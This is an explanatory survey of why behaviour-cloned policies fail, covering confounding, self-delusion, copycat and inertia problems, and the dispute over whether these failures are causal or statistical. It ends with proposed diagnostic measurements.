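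The clone here has unlimited data, all four combinations of inputs occur, and it fits $P(a \mid x)$ perfectly. But the earlier obstacle still confounds the light with the expert's action, because a noisy reading of the current obstacle only partly blocks that path. Measuring the density ratio doesn't reveal the danger either. On the inputs the learner observes, the ratio is only 0.25/0.054, or 4.6, so the density-ratio bound would wrongly put the deployed error at no more than 4.6%.

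### The learner's own actions as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this kind of failure with a simpler problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not given the prize's location, correctly learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize.

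Now the model picks a box at random, say box 1. In the training data, a choice of box 1 meant that the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

In the general version, a hidden context $c$, such as the location of the prize, stays fixed for a whole episode. The learner has taken actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ and received observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$. Conditioning on the whole history gives the first formula below, and treating the learner's own actions as interventions gives the second.

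$$P(c \mid a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi^*(a_i \mid c)\; P(o_i \mid c, a_i)$$

$$P(c \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(o_i \mid c, a_i)$$

The only difference is the factor $\pi^*(a_i \mid c)$, the probability that the expert would take action $a_i$ in context $c$. It belongs in the formula when the expert chose the actions, because the expert knew the context. When the learner chose them without knowing the context, the actions give no information about it beyond what the observations provide. In the noisy-sensor example, the expert never makes a mistake, so the factor is 0 or 1 and the clone treats the light as proof of where the obstacle was.

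Swamy and colleagues derive the same two formulas, using do-calculus for the second. They also count missing inputs as model misspecification, so their paper describes the problem in both causal and statistical terms. The mathematics of this kind of failure is the same under both descriptions.

Ortega and colleagues state that with a hidden context, the bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has. This is right for a learner that fits the demonstrations and then treats its own actions as the expert's. They add that the effect is small if the observations soon reveal the context, since both formulas then give nearly the same answer.

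Their remedy, like DAgger, has the expert label the learner's own runs. In the noisy-sensor example, suppose the learner drives by the rule "copy the light" for as long as the expert did, and the expert labels every step. In the combined data, the expert brakes on about 75% of the steps where the light is off and the sensor reports an obstacle, up from 8.3%. After retraining, the learner follows the sensor, and the deployed error falls from 50% to 10%.

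Recorded demonstrations can't supply such labels. If the learner picks a different action from the one recorded, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the learner's action may come from a different context. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden variable. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, develops a method that works under such assumptions. It learns a policy that uses the history to infer what the expert knew, while trying to remove correlations caused by noise that affects the recorded actions.

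The argument also applies to language models. Ortega and colleagues imagine an ordering assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer replies that there are tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. People who write "cheeseburgers are on the menu" have usually seen the menu, so a model trained on their text can treat its own guess as evidence of what the menu contains.

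### Five arms and one-in-five success

Both groups test the argument on a problem with five slot-machine arms, one of which is best. The expert knows which arm is best but sometimes pulls another. The learner doesn't know and gets only noisy feedback after each pull.

In the version by Ortega and colleagues, the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the learner treats its own pull as the expert's, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, against any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third, so a failed pull still doubles them overall. In two of the three 20-round runs printed in the paper, this learner settled on a wrong arm. In all three runs, the learner that treated its pulls as interventions pulled the best arm in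 at least four of the last five rounds.

Swamy and colleagues ran a larger version that varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong, with 100 runs of 2,000 steps at each setting. The learner that did not treat its own actions as evidence matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information. The other learner matched the expert at some settings and failed completely at others, with abrupt transitions between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random on the first step and kept pulling it, so it was right in one run out of five.

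The transitions are abrupt because, over 2,000 steps, even a small average drift in the odds in one direction decides the outcome. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four arms at random. Each pull then multiplies the odds of the chosen arm by 0.9/0.025 = 36. If the feedback is wrong 10% of the time, a negative result divides the odds by 9, so they still grow fourfold. With a 2% error rate, a negative result divides them by 49, so they shrink and the learner gradually gives up a bad arm.

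A less reliable expert makes this failure less likely, because the learner then gives less weight to its own pulls. Swamy and colleagues also find this, and connect it to the lower density ratio between learner and expert.

Both learners in this experiment compute their beliefs exactly from the true probabilities, so neither is affected by limited data, limited capacity or failed optimisation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that latching *can* occur without these problems. Because neither learner is a trained network, however, it doesn't show how often trained networks latch for this reason.

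Swamy and colleagues also prove bounds for long episodes in which the history gradually reveals the context. For methods like DAgger, the average gap per step is at most the error that remains late in the episode, multiplied by a measure of how hard it is to recover from a mistake. For cloning, their bound is the sum of the errors at all steps, including the early ones when the learner doesn't yet know the context.

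They illustrate the difference with the example of a cliff. A learner falls off at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, so its error per step goes to zero. But its chance of still being on the path after $T$ steps is only $1/(T+1)$, so it eventually falls and receives no reward after that. Because this example has no hidden context, it shows how early mistakes can be permanent but not how confounding causes them.

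Swamy and colleagues trained networks on two simulated running tasks, comparing policies that see only the current state with policies that see the last five states and four actions. In HalfCheetah, the expert knows a target speed that changes from one episode to the next, while the learner is told only whether it is above or below that speed. In Ant, the learner finds out the target speed after 200 steps. In each task, the learner had 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps.

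With the history added, plain cloning earned less reward on both tasks. DAgger showed no similarly sharp drop, and with the history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better in its own runs. This fits the theory, but DAgger also received 180 extra labelled runs on HalfCheetah and 225 on Ant, giving it about eight to ten times as much data as cloning. Each result averages only four training runs, and the number of demonstrations for cloning never changed. A shortage of data could therefore explain some of the harm from the history.

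### Cars that don't start again

The best-known driving results come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Wang, Devin and colleagues. They trained policies on 2.5 million frames from Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each policy received a front camera image and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions the overhead view also showed the car's own past positions, or a road map. The overhead view either turned with the car or kept north at the top.

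| Overhead view | Added to it | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turns with car | nothing | 0.989 | 269 | 3.38 |
| turns with car | past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 6.49 |
| turns with car | map | 1.010 | 219 | 4.12 |
| north up | nothing | 0.969 | 236 | 2.46 |
| north up | past positions | 0.853 | 97 | 6.60 |
| north up | map | 0.975 | 214 | 3.46 |

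Policies given past positions predicted the expert better but drove much worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows and call them strong evidence of causal misidentification. Wang and colleagues say the policies drove worse because they overfit to the expert's data distribution. This can't be overfitting in the ordinary sense, because the loss on unseen demonstrations fell.

The map is a useful comparison that de Haan and colleagues leave out. It contains no record of the car's actions, but adding it also made the driving worse, though by less than adding the history did and without improving the held-out loss. Extra inputs may therefore do some harm in general, with the history doing more. The collision counts vary between runs by about as much as the averages, but the history's effect is in the same direction in both views.

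Past positions also contain useful information, since one image doesn't show how fast the car is going. In principle, a policy that receives them should drive better. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training data, so we can't tell from their results whether more driving data would have closed the gap.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy, tested in the CARLA simulator, that received one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command. When the expert's car is stationary, for example at a red light, it usually stays stationary in the next frame too. The cloned policy learned to link zero speed with not accelerating, and often failed to start again after a stop. The paper calls this the inertia problem. It is a form of latching, even though the policy receives a single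 speed instead of a history, because that speed indicates what the car has just been doing.

They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and measured the share of episodes that failed because the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. This share rose with more data. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours drove best.

More driving data should have helped if the only problem was that a small dataset contained too few restarts. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the extra hours contained too little variety, since they all came from one small town. Another possible explanation is the noisy sensor. The expert in this study knew the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians, whereas the policy had to infer them from an image. If the current speed predicts the expert's next action more reliably than the image does, more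 data only reinforces the policy's tendency to stay still. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the same network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. The policy still sometimes failed to start moving.

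### Measuring repetition

A car may stand still for several reasons, so it helps to measure copying directly. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* does this with six simulated robots. The learner sees joint positions from the last two frames, but not the joint velocities or external forces that the expert sees. A separate small network then predicts each action from the previous nine. If a policy copies its own past actions, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's.

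The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six robots. The prediction error for the clone was about a third of the expert's on HalfCheetah, an eighth on Hopper and less than a thirtieth on Humanoid. On the robots where the clone's actions were most predictable relative to the expert's, the clone also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

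The same paper proposes a remedy that needs only the recordings. A second network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the expert's present action, and training penalises the policy when the prediction succeeds. This discourages the policy from keeping information about the previous action beyond what that action shares with the present one.

| Robot | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
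|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The extra frame raised the average reward on five of the six robots. The clones copied but still did better than with one frame, because the second frame lets a policy infer velocities. "More information leads to worse performance" is therefore not a reliable test for copying, since a policy can gain more from the useful part of a history than it loses by copying.

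On Hopper, a simpler version of the remedy, with only the second network, had more than ten times the held-out error of plain cloning but earned more than twice the reward. The noisy-sensor example shows the same pattern, since following the sensor has a held-out error of 10% and copying the light has 1%. But less is hidden here than in that example, because two frames of positions reveal most of what the expert saw. The remedy's success on Ant and HalfCheetah also suggests that two frames contain nearly enough information to match the expert. On those robots, copying looks more like a shortcut that training happened to produce than the best possible use of the inputs.

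### Does copying fade with more data?

Recent robot policies don't always copy their previous actions. Diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and usually plan a block of many steps at once. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) measures how strongly successive actions depend on each other in the policy's runs, and divides this by the same measure for the expert. For modern diffusion policies the ratio was well below 1, meaning that they used their past actions less than the expert did. The paper's remedy is to train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which is nearly the opposite of hiding the previous action.

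In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of policy on a real two-armed robot, using four tasks that require memory. In one, the robot has to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl that may already contain some. The table gives success rates, except for the stacking puzzle, where it gives the average share of the task completed.

| Task | Current observation only | Plain history | History, also predicting past actions | Key frames only |
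|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Mug replacement | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

Adding a plain history lowered the success rate on two tasks and raised it on two, though some of these differences amount to only a few trials. For drawer search, 11.1% is two successes in 18. The failures looked like misuse of the history. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

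In the last column, the policy receives the current observation and a few key moments from the past, such as each time the robot dropped marshmallows into the bowl. A vision-language model selects these moments using a short description that engineers write for each task. Many different histories then produce the same input to the policy. Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that this works because the real bottleneck is coverage. In their account, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a deployed robot soon has a history unlike any in the demonstrations.

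One of their tests in simulation supports this. The robot must enter a seven-digit password, so it has to track how many buttons it has pressed. They trained the policy's image encoder to predict that number, and its predictions improved on unseen demonstrations. But in the policy's own runs, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the task score fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The network had learned to extract the number only from histories like the expert's, so training it to extract the right information did not help.

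They also varied the number of demonstrations for mug replacement, where the robot must swap the mug in a coffee machine for another. The main comparison used 200 of the 900 demonstrations they had collected. As they added more, the policy with a plain history got worse at first, but with enough demonstrations it matched the success rate of the key-frame policy.

So the problem faded on this task. Spencer and colleagues' account would predict this, since the past contains everything the policy needs. The first frame of the episode shows which mug started in the machine. This is only one task, though, and an engineer who stopped partway through the experiment would have concluded that more data makes things worse. The rise in inertia failures that Codevilla and colleagues saw between 2 and 100 hours might also have reversed with more varied driving, or it might not have if the image lacked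 information the expert had.

The drawer search also shows that a policy is sometimes right to treat its own actions as the expert's. The robot must find keys in one of six drawers. Before each demonstration, the human operator chose which cabinet to open first and whether to search from the top or the bottom, and the learner never sees this choice. The choice affects only the operator's actions, not where the keys are, so the π-backdoor criterion allows cloning. If the robot has started at the top left, it should carry on as an operator who started there would. If it ignored its own actions as evidence of a plan, it could switch search orders halfway through. The second of the two formulas for the hidden context is therefore right only when the context also affects what the learner observes or how well its actions turn out.

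The largest recent study of scale gives more reason to think that data helps. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained policies on more than 8,300 hours of human play in 3D video games. Their best model plays a variety of games at a level competitive with people, and they report that causal reasoning improves as the model and the training data grow. This is good evidence that scale can weaken shortcuts in cloned policies. It doesn't contradict the noisy-sensor example, where the clone's inputs leave out something the expert saw, so even a clone that fits the data perfectly copies the light.

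## What would make the failure a causal one

A cloned policy can fail because informative cases are rare in the demonstrations, because they never occur, or because the learner can't represent the expert's policy. It can also fail because the expert's decision had a hidden cause, or because the learner treats its own past actions as evidence about a hidden context. Whether any of these is a "causal problem" depends on the definition, and the two camps use different ones.

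### Four meanings of "causal problem"

1. Confounding: the observational and interventional conditionals differ, so the recordings don't show what would happen if someone set the variable from outside.
2. Persistence: more demonstrations of the same kind would not cure the failure.
3. Causal remedy: a cure requires an intervention, or an assumption about what causes what.
4. Feedback: the failure arises because the policy's actions cause its later inputs.

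Spencer and colleagues tested for confounding in the setups of the 2019 paper and report that they "failed to find true confounders". De Haan and colleagues rely more on two other arguments, that current actions cause future observations and so create new nuisance correlates, and that finding the real causes takes active intervention. The two papers agree about feedback, and the 2021 explanation, that a policy's decisions shape its later inputs, is also a causal claim.

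Bareinboim and colleagues link confounding to failures that persist despite more data. They sort questions into three levels (seeing, doing and imagining) and place supervised learning at the level of seeing. They argue that more data, memory and computation would not solve every decision problem. This is right when the recordings are confounded, but a failure can also persist for other reasons.

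| Case | Confounding | Persistence | Causal remedy | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few data | no | no | no | yes |
| Combinations never seen | undefined | yes | usually | sometimes |
| Restricted learner | no | yes | no | usually |
| Hidden cause, one decision | yes | yes | yes, unless a sensor can record the cause | no |
| Hidden context with history | yes | usually | yes, unless a sensor can record the context | yes |

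The meaning of "causal" in the feedback column is the easiest to defend and the least useful. "Copy the light" is wrong on 1% of recorded steps but 50% on the road, only because braking feeds back into the light, so a shortage of data counts as causal. The drone that can't see the tail light makes a single decision, which allows no feedback, so the clearest case of a hidden common cause doesn't count. Spencer and colleagues remark in a footnote that actions affect later states in any interesting imitation problem, so by this meaning nearly every failure in a control task would be causal.

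Persistence is too broad as well. The threshold rule with two signals and a light stays wrong on unlimited data, although nothing is hidden and the two conditionals agree. One extra input that combines the two signals cures it, and an engineer could find that input without any view about causes. (Knowing that the light is a nuisance variable would also help, but the cure doesn't require it.)

Whether a single decision is confounded depends on which two variables one compares. The tail light confounds the relationship between the driver's action and the outcome, but not the one between the traffic and the action. Every action in the recordings turns out well, but half would turn out badly if someone chose the actions at random.

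The compass example by Tagor and colleagues has the same gap between action and outcome. When the compass reads 0 and the expert takes the exposed route, the trip always succeeds, because the expert takes that route only when the compass reading and the direction the expert is facing together rule out wind. If someone ordered the exposed route whenever the compass read 0, 60% of those trips would succeed. For a single decision, this comparison matters more than the one between input and action, because the policy is meant to produce good outcomes.

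The causal-remedy cells for the two hidden cases are open to dispute. A camera that records the tail light turns the problem into ordinary cloning, and installing a camera isn't an intervention in Pearl's sense. An engineer would normally choose that camera because of the causal belief that drivers react to tail lights, but could also try sensors one by one. Without a new sensor, the compass problem requires a causal diagram, and the tail-light problem has no solution.

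The last row includes "usually" because the history eventually reveals some contexts. The robot that swaps mugs could see in its first frame which mug started in the machine, and more demonstrations closed the gap, so that task arguably belongs in the first row.

### Why missing combinations are the hardest to assign

The confounding and causal-remedy columns mostly agree, except for combinations that never occur in the recordings. For those, $P(a \mid x)$ is undefined, so it can't be compared with $P(a \mid do(x))$.

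The broader concept of identification in causal inference covers this case. A quantity is identified if all causal models that satisfy the stated assumptions and generate the same distribution of recordings give it the same value. The usual way to identify a quantity is the adjustment formula, which averages $P(a \mid x, z)$ over the values of some other variables $Z$. The formula requires $Z$ to block the back-door paths, which rules out confounding. It also requires every $x$ to occur together with every $z$ that has positive probability, since otherwise some terms are undefined. Epidemiologists call this second condition positivity, and it is the same kind of requirement as full support.

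The robot's demonstrations paired each camera viewpoint with a single instruction, so an operator who followed the instruction and one who followed the viewpoint would produce the same recordings. Neither operator's choices are confounded, because the inputs include everything either operator reacts to. But the right action for a new pairing isn't identified, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent both operators.

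If "causal problem" means a failure of identification, missing combinations count as causal problems, just as hidden causes do. Too little data and a restricted learner are then estimation problems, in which the recordings would determine the right policy but the learner doesn't find it. This seems the most useful distinction because it separates limits on what the recordings could ever show from faults in how a learner uses them.

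It also exposes a gap in the 2021 argument. Spencer and colleagues state that cloning is consistent when the learner observes everything and has unlimited data with full support. Consistency also requires a learner that can represent the expert. Cloning could fail if any of these conditions is broken, but they attribute the failure only to finite data and misspecification. They treat hidden causes separately, as a concession. Missing support appears later in the paper as the unbounded density ratio of their hard regime, but only together with a misspecified learner.

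They have a partial defence. If nothing is hidden and the inputs arise in the same way as in the demonstrations, a policy with zero error over the whole population of demonstrations never encounters a combination that the expert didn't. Missing combinations therefore can't cause a failure unless something else exposes the policy to them. In the robot example, an experimenter moved the camera. In the example of the light that showed the current decision in the recordings, the timing of the frame changed. In other systems, a small error left by limited data or a limited network leads the policy to combinations the expert never encountered.

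When the failure comes from the policy's own remaining error, Spencer and colleagues can fairly say that it began as a statistical one. But when someone changes the environment, the learner has to rely on relationships that survive the change, and the recordings don't contain the information needed to identify them.

Tagor and colleagues list three separate sources of distribution shift: non-overlap (the learner reaches places the demonstrations don't cover), confounding, and structural change between training and deployment. They say that fixing one doesn't fix another. In their large ant maze, a clone with the right inputs still drifted out of the demonstrated area.

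### Is covariate shift a rival explanation?

Spencer and colleagues offer covariate shift as an alternative to the causal explanation, but de Haan and colleagues connect the two. They call causal misidentification an effect of distributional shift, and also write that the shift problem is often due to causal misidentification. Both can be true because the two can form a loop. A policy that relies on the light changes how often the light is on, and that change exposes the policy's reliance on it.

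Feedback explains why the inputs occur with different frequencies in deployment, but covariate shift also requires $P(a \mid x)$ to stay the same. Causal theory supplies a reason for that stability. As *Causal Machine Learning* sets out, the joint distribution of the variables in a causal diagram is a product of factors, one for each variable given its direct causes:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

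Intervening on some variables removes their factors and leaves the others unchanged. The expert's rule is the factor for the expert's action. If the policy's inputs include all the causes of that action and none of its effects, what the expert would do at each input stays the same when other parts of the system change.

In the braking example, whether the failure is a case of covariate shift depends on the inputs. It is when the inputs are the obstacle and the light, because the expert's action given both is the same whoever drives. With the light as the only input, it is not covariate shift, because the probability that the expert would brake when the light is on falls from 0.99 to 0.5 once the "copy the light" policy controls the car.

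In 2012, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues drew a related distinction between causal learning, which predicts an effect from its causes, and anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effects. Predicting braking from the road is causal, while predicting it from a light that the braking switches on is anticausal. In the anticausal case, the conditional distribution of the target given the input is usually unstable.

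Suppose such a light is wrong on 10% of steps. In town, where the driver brakes half the time, a lit light means braking with probability 0.9. On a motorway, where the driver brakes on 5% of steps, the probability is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 0.32$$

Neither the driver's rule nor the wiring has changed.

So the covariate-shift account is correct in the fully observed case because of a causal fact about the inputs. That doesn't make it causal by definition, since one could ask the expert for labels in the learner's states and check whether $P(a \mid x)$ has changed, without mentioning causes. A stable $P(a \mid x)$ also doesn't prove that the inputs include the causes. For example, the drone's traffic data omit the tail light, yet the driver's action frequencies given the traffic stay at one half.

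With hidden causes, the conditional distribution of the expert's action given the observation often does change, so "covariate shift" is the wrong name for the resulting failures. In the compass example, the expert's use of the exposed route at reading 0 drops from 60% to 14% when the wind picks up. In the noisy obstacle sensor example, when the light is off and the sensor reports an obstacle, the expert brakes 8% of the time in the recordings but would brake 90% of the time once the copying policy drives.

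Stability can also serve as a test for causes. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016. This method takes data from several environments, finds every set of inputs for which the conditional is the same in all of them, and keeps only the inputs that belong to every such set. Suppose we add recordings from a second town, where obstacles appear with probability 0.05 per step and disappear with probability 0.2.

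| Inputs used | Quantity compared | First town | Second town | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | P(brake) | 0.5 | 0.2 | no |
| light | P(brake), light on | 0.99 | 0.8 | no |
| obstacle | P(brake), obstacle present | 1 | 1 | yes |
| obstacle and light | P(brake), obstacle present | 1 | 1 | yes |

Only the obstacle belongs to both stable sets, so the method correctly picks it without intervening on the light or querying the expert. But the method assumes that drivers in both towns follow the same rule, which is a causal assumption.

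It fails on the light that shows the current decision. That light matches the braking perfectly in both towns, so the light alone is also a stable set, and no input belongs to all three stable sets. Data from a town where some cars have dead bulbs would fix this. More environments help only if the misleading relationship differs between them.

### What "confounder" and "misspecification" cover

Part of the disagreement comes from two words. "Confounder" has at least four uses in this literature:

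| Source | What counts as a confounder |
|---|---|
| De Haan and colleagues | the previous state and action, even though the learner can observe them |
| Schulte and Poupart | only an unobserved common cause |
| Shao | an unrecorded variable that influences both the action and the outcome |
| Guo and colleagues | the misleading input itself, such as the car's speed |

The braking example has no confounder under Schulte and Poupart's definition, but the light counts as one in Guo and colleagues' usage. Readers would predict the same number of mistakes whichever meaning they used.

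"Misspecification" also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, the learner has all the inputs, but the set of candidate policies doesn't include the expert's rule. Spencer and colleagues also write that partial observability removes realizability, so even in the 2021 paper a missing input can count as misspecification. Tagor and colleagues, from the causal side, blame the failures in their mazes on a "fundamentally misspecified conditioning set". One camp would accurately call the unseen tail light a confounder, and the other would just as accurately call it a source of misspecification.

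Both camps could also agree that the failure in the basic braking example is due to finite data. The remaining disagreement is a factual one about which of the five cases describes a given robot or car.

### How later authors describe the dispute

The two groups seem to have been on friendly terms. De Haan and colleagues thank Drew Bagnell, who later co-wrote the objection, for feedback on a draft. The 2021 paper calls De Haan and colleagues' work important and thanks Levine and Jayaraman for discussions about the role of causality.

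Some later authors treat the two accounts as names for one problem. Tagor and colleagues list feedback-driven covariate shift, the copycat problem and confounding in driving, alongside the 2019 paper, as variations "studied under different names". Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues likewise cite the 2021 paper as a discussion of the same problem. This is fair for the fully observed case, but the names don't all refer to the same fault. Tagor and colleagues classify non-overlap and confounding separately, and they prove that reweighting the demonstrations can't remove confounding.

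Guo and colleagues reject the objection more directly, saying that Spencer and colleagues "even denied" causal confusion and attributed it to covariate shift. That is a little unfair, since the 2021 paper accepts that the failures are real and denies only that they are causal. Guo and colleagues also say that the hazard remains whatever it is called, and that no fix for one instance has been shown to work on another. This would be unsurprising if the instances come from different rows of the table, because adding a sensor won't help a policy that lacks data, nor will more data reveal a tail light that the policy can't observe.

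Later papers also use the causal label for different problems. The 2019 paper assumed that the learner sees everything the expert sees, yet Tagor and colleagues cite it when describing what happens to methods that ignore unobserved confounders. Shao likewise writes that hidden confounders can "causally confuse" an imitator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead use "causal confusion" to mean attending to irrelevant, non-causal factors, which they say is common in training neural networks generally. They also describe the 2019 remedy as counterfactual data augmentation, although it searches over masks using rewards or expert queries.

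*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* uses "causal confusion" to mean spurious correlations that stop a policy from working in new environments. Its definition doesn't mention feedback. When its policy received every input, it succeeded only 2% of the time. The paper suggests two reasons, the amount of irrelevant input and too little training with all inputs switched on. The second would be an ordinary training problem.

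Schulte and Poupart come closest to an independent verdict, though they study how actions affect rewards rather than how inputs affect the expert. They conclude that when a learner relies on another agent's recorded experience, conditional and causal probabilities are equal if both see the same things, but differ if the learner can't see everything that agent saw. This supports Spencer and colleagues on the setting of the 2019 paper, and the causal view wherever the expert knows more than the learner.

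### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

Five measurements would do much to settle which case a system is in. The table lists the result each diagnosis predicts. Except in the column on inputs set by hand, the entries describe error in deployment rather than held-out error, which can fall while driving gets worse.

| Diagnosis | More demonstrations | Larger model | Expert's missing inputs added | Inputs set by hand | Expert labels on the learner's runs |
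|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few data | falls towards zero | little change | nothing to add | expert acts as recorded | falls quickly |
| Combinations never seen | no reliable change | no reliable change | nothing to add | no recorded cases to compare | falls if the learner reaches those cases |
| Restricted learner | levels off | falls | nothing to add | expert acts as recorded | levels off at the best rule it can represent |
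| Hidden cause, one decision | levels off | levels off | falls | expert's action or its outcome differs | no change |
| Hidden context with history | levels off, or rises | levels off | falls | expert acts differently | falls to what the inputs allow |

The obvious first test is to train on more demonstrations, but comparing two dataset sizes isn't enough, because a policy can get worse before it gets better as demonstrations are added. This happened on the mug task to the policy with a history. It also helps to count the cases that distinguish the candidate rules, since hours of driving can be misleading.

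Counting alone can't show whether a case is rare or never occurs. If 1,000 independent steps contain no such case, its true frequency could still be about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$). An engineer who knows that the light is wired to the pedal, and that the recorder saves each frame after the driver acts, can say the case will never appear. So we sometimes need causal knowledge to tell whether the problem is finite data, as Spencer and colleagues describe, or a lack of support.

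The test with a larger model should keep the demonstrations and the training procedure fixed, unlike Spencer and colleagues' repeats of earlier experiments. Training error is a useful supplement. On a large and varied dataset, it never reaches zero if the learner can't represent a deterministic expert, or if the learner is missing an input the expert uses. Only the larger model or the added sensor can show which of these is the cause.

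The added inputs should be ones that the expert used. An extra sensor that merely correlates with the action may do harm, as the compass did. This test is easy to run in simulation, where the expert is often a program with a known list of inputs.

Setting inputs by hand measures confounding directly only if the expert's response is measured too. Switching the light and watching the *policy* shows whether it relies on the light, which it could do in four of the five cases. An informative test would disconnect the light at random moments while the expert drives, and compare the expert's actions with those recorded for the same inputs in normal driving. This isn't enough for the tail-light problem, where someone has to set the action and observe the outcome.

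DAgger, which collects expert labels on the learner's own runs, can distinguish the two cases with hidden context. The labels add nothing new when there is a single decision, because the learner's inputs have the same distribution as the expert's. When the inputs include a history, the new labels break the link between past actions and the hidden context, which cut the error from 50% to 10% in the noisy-sensor example. But DAgger also adds data, so a fair comparison would give a second learner the same number of new labels from ordinary expert driving. If that learner improves just as much, the problem was probably a shortage of data.

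The diagnosis is already fairly clear for some published systems. The camera-angle failure comes from combinations missing from the data. The ant mazes have a hidden cause by design, along with feedback over hundreds of steps. The 2019 failure on MountainCar was probably due to a shortage of data, because cloning did well there with more samples even though the previous action was still among its inputs.

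Either a hidden context or a lack of variety in the data could explain why cars stalled more often with more training data in Codevilla and colleagues' driving study. One test would be to have the simulator give the policy the exact positions of vehicles and pedestrians, as it did for the expert. If stalling then fell as the hours of training data increased, missing information would be the likely cause. If stalling still rose, the repetitive driving data would be the more likely cause.
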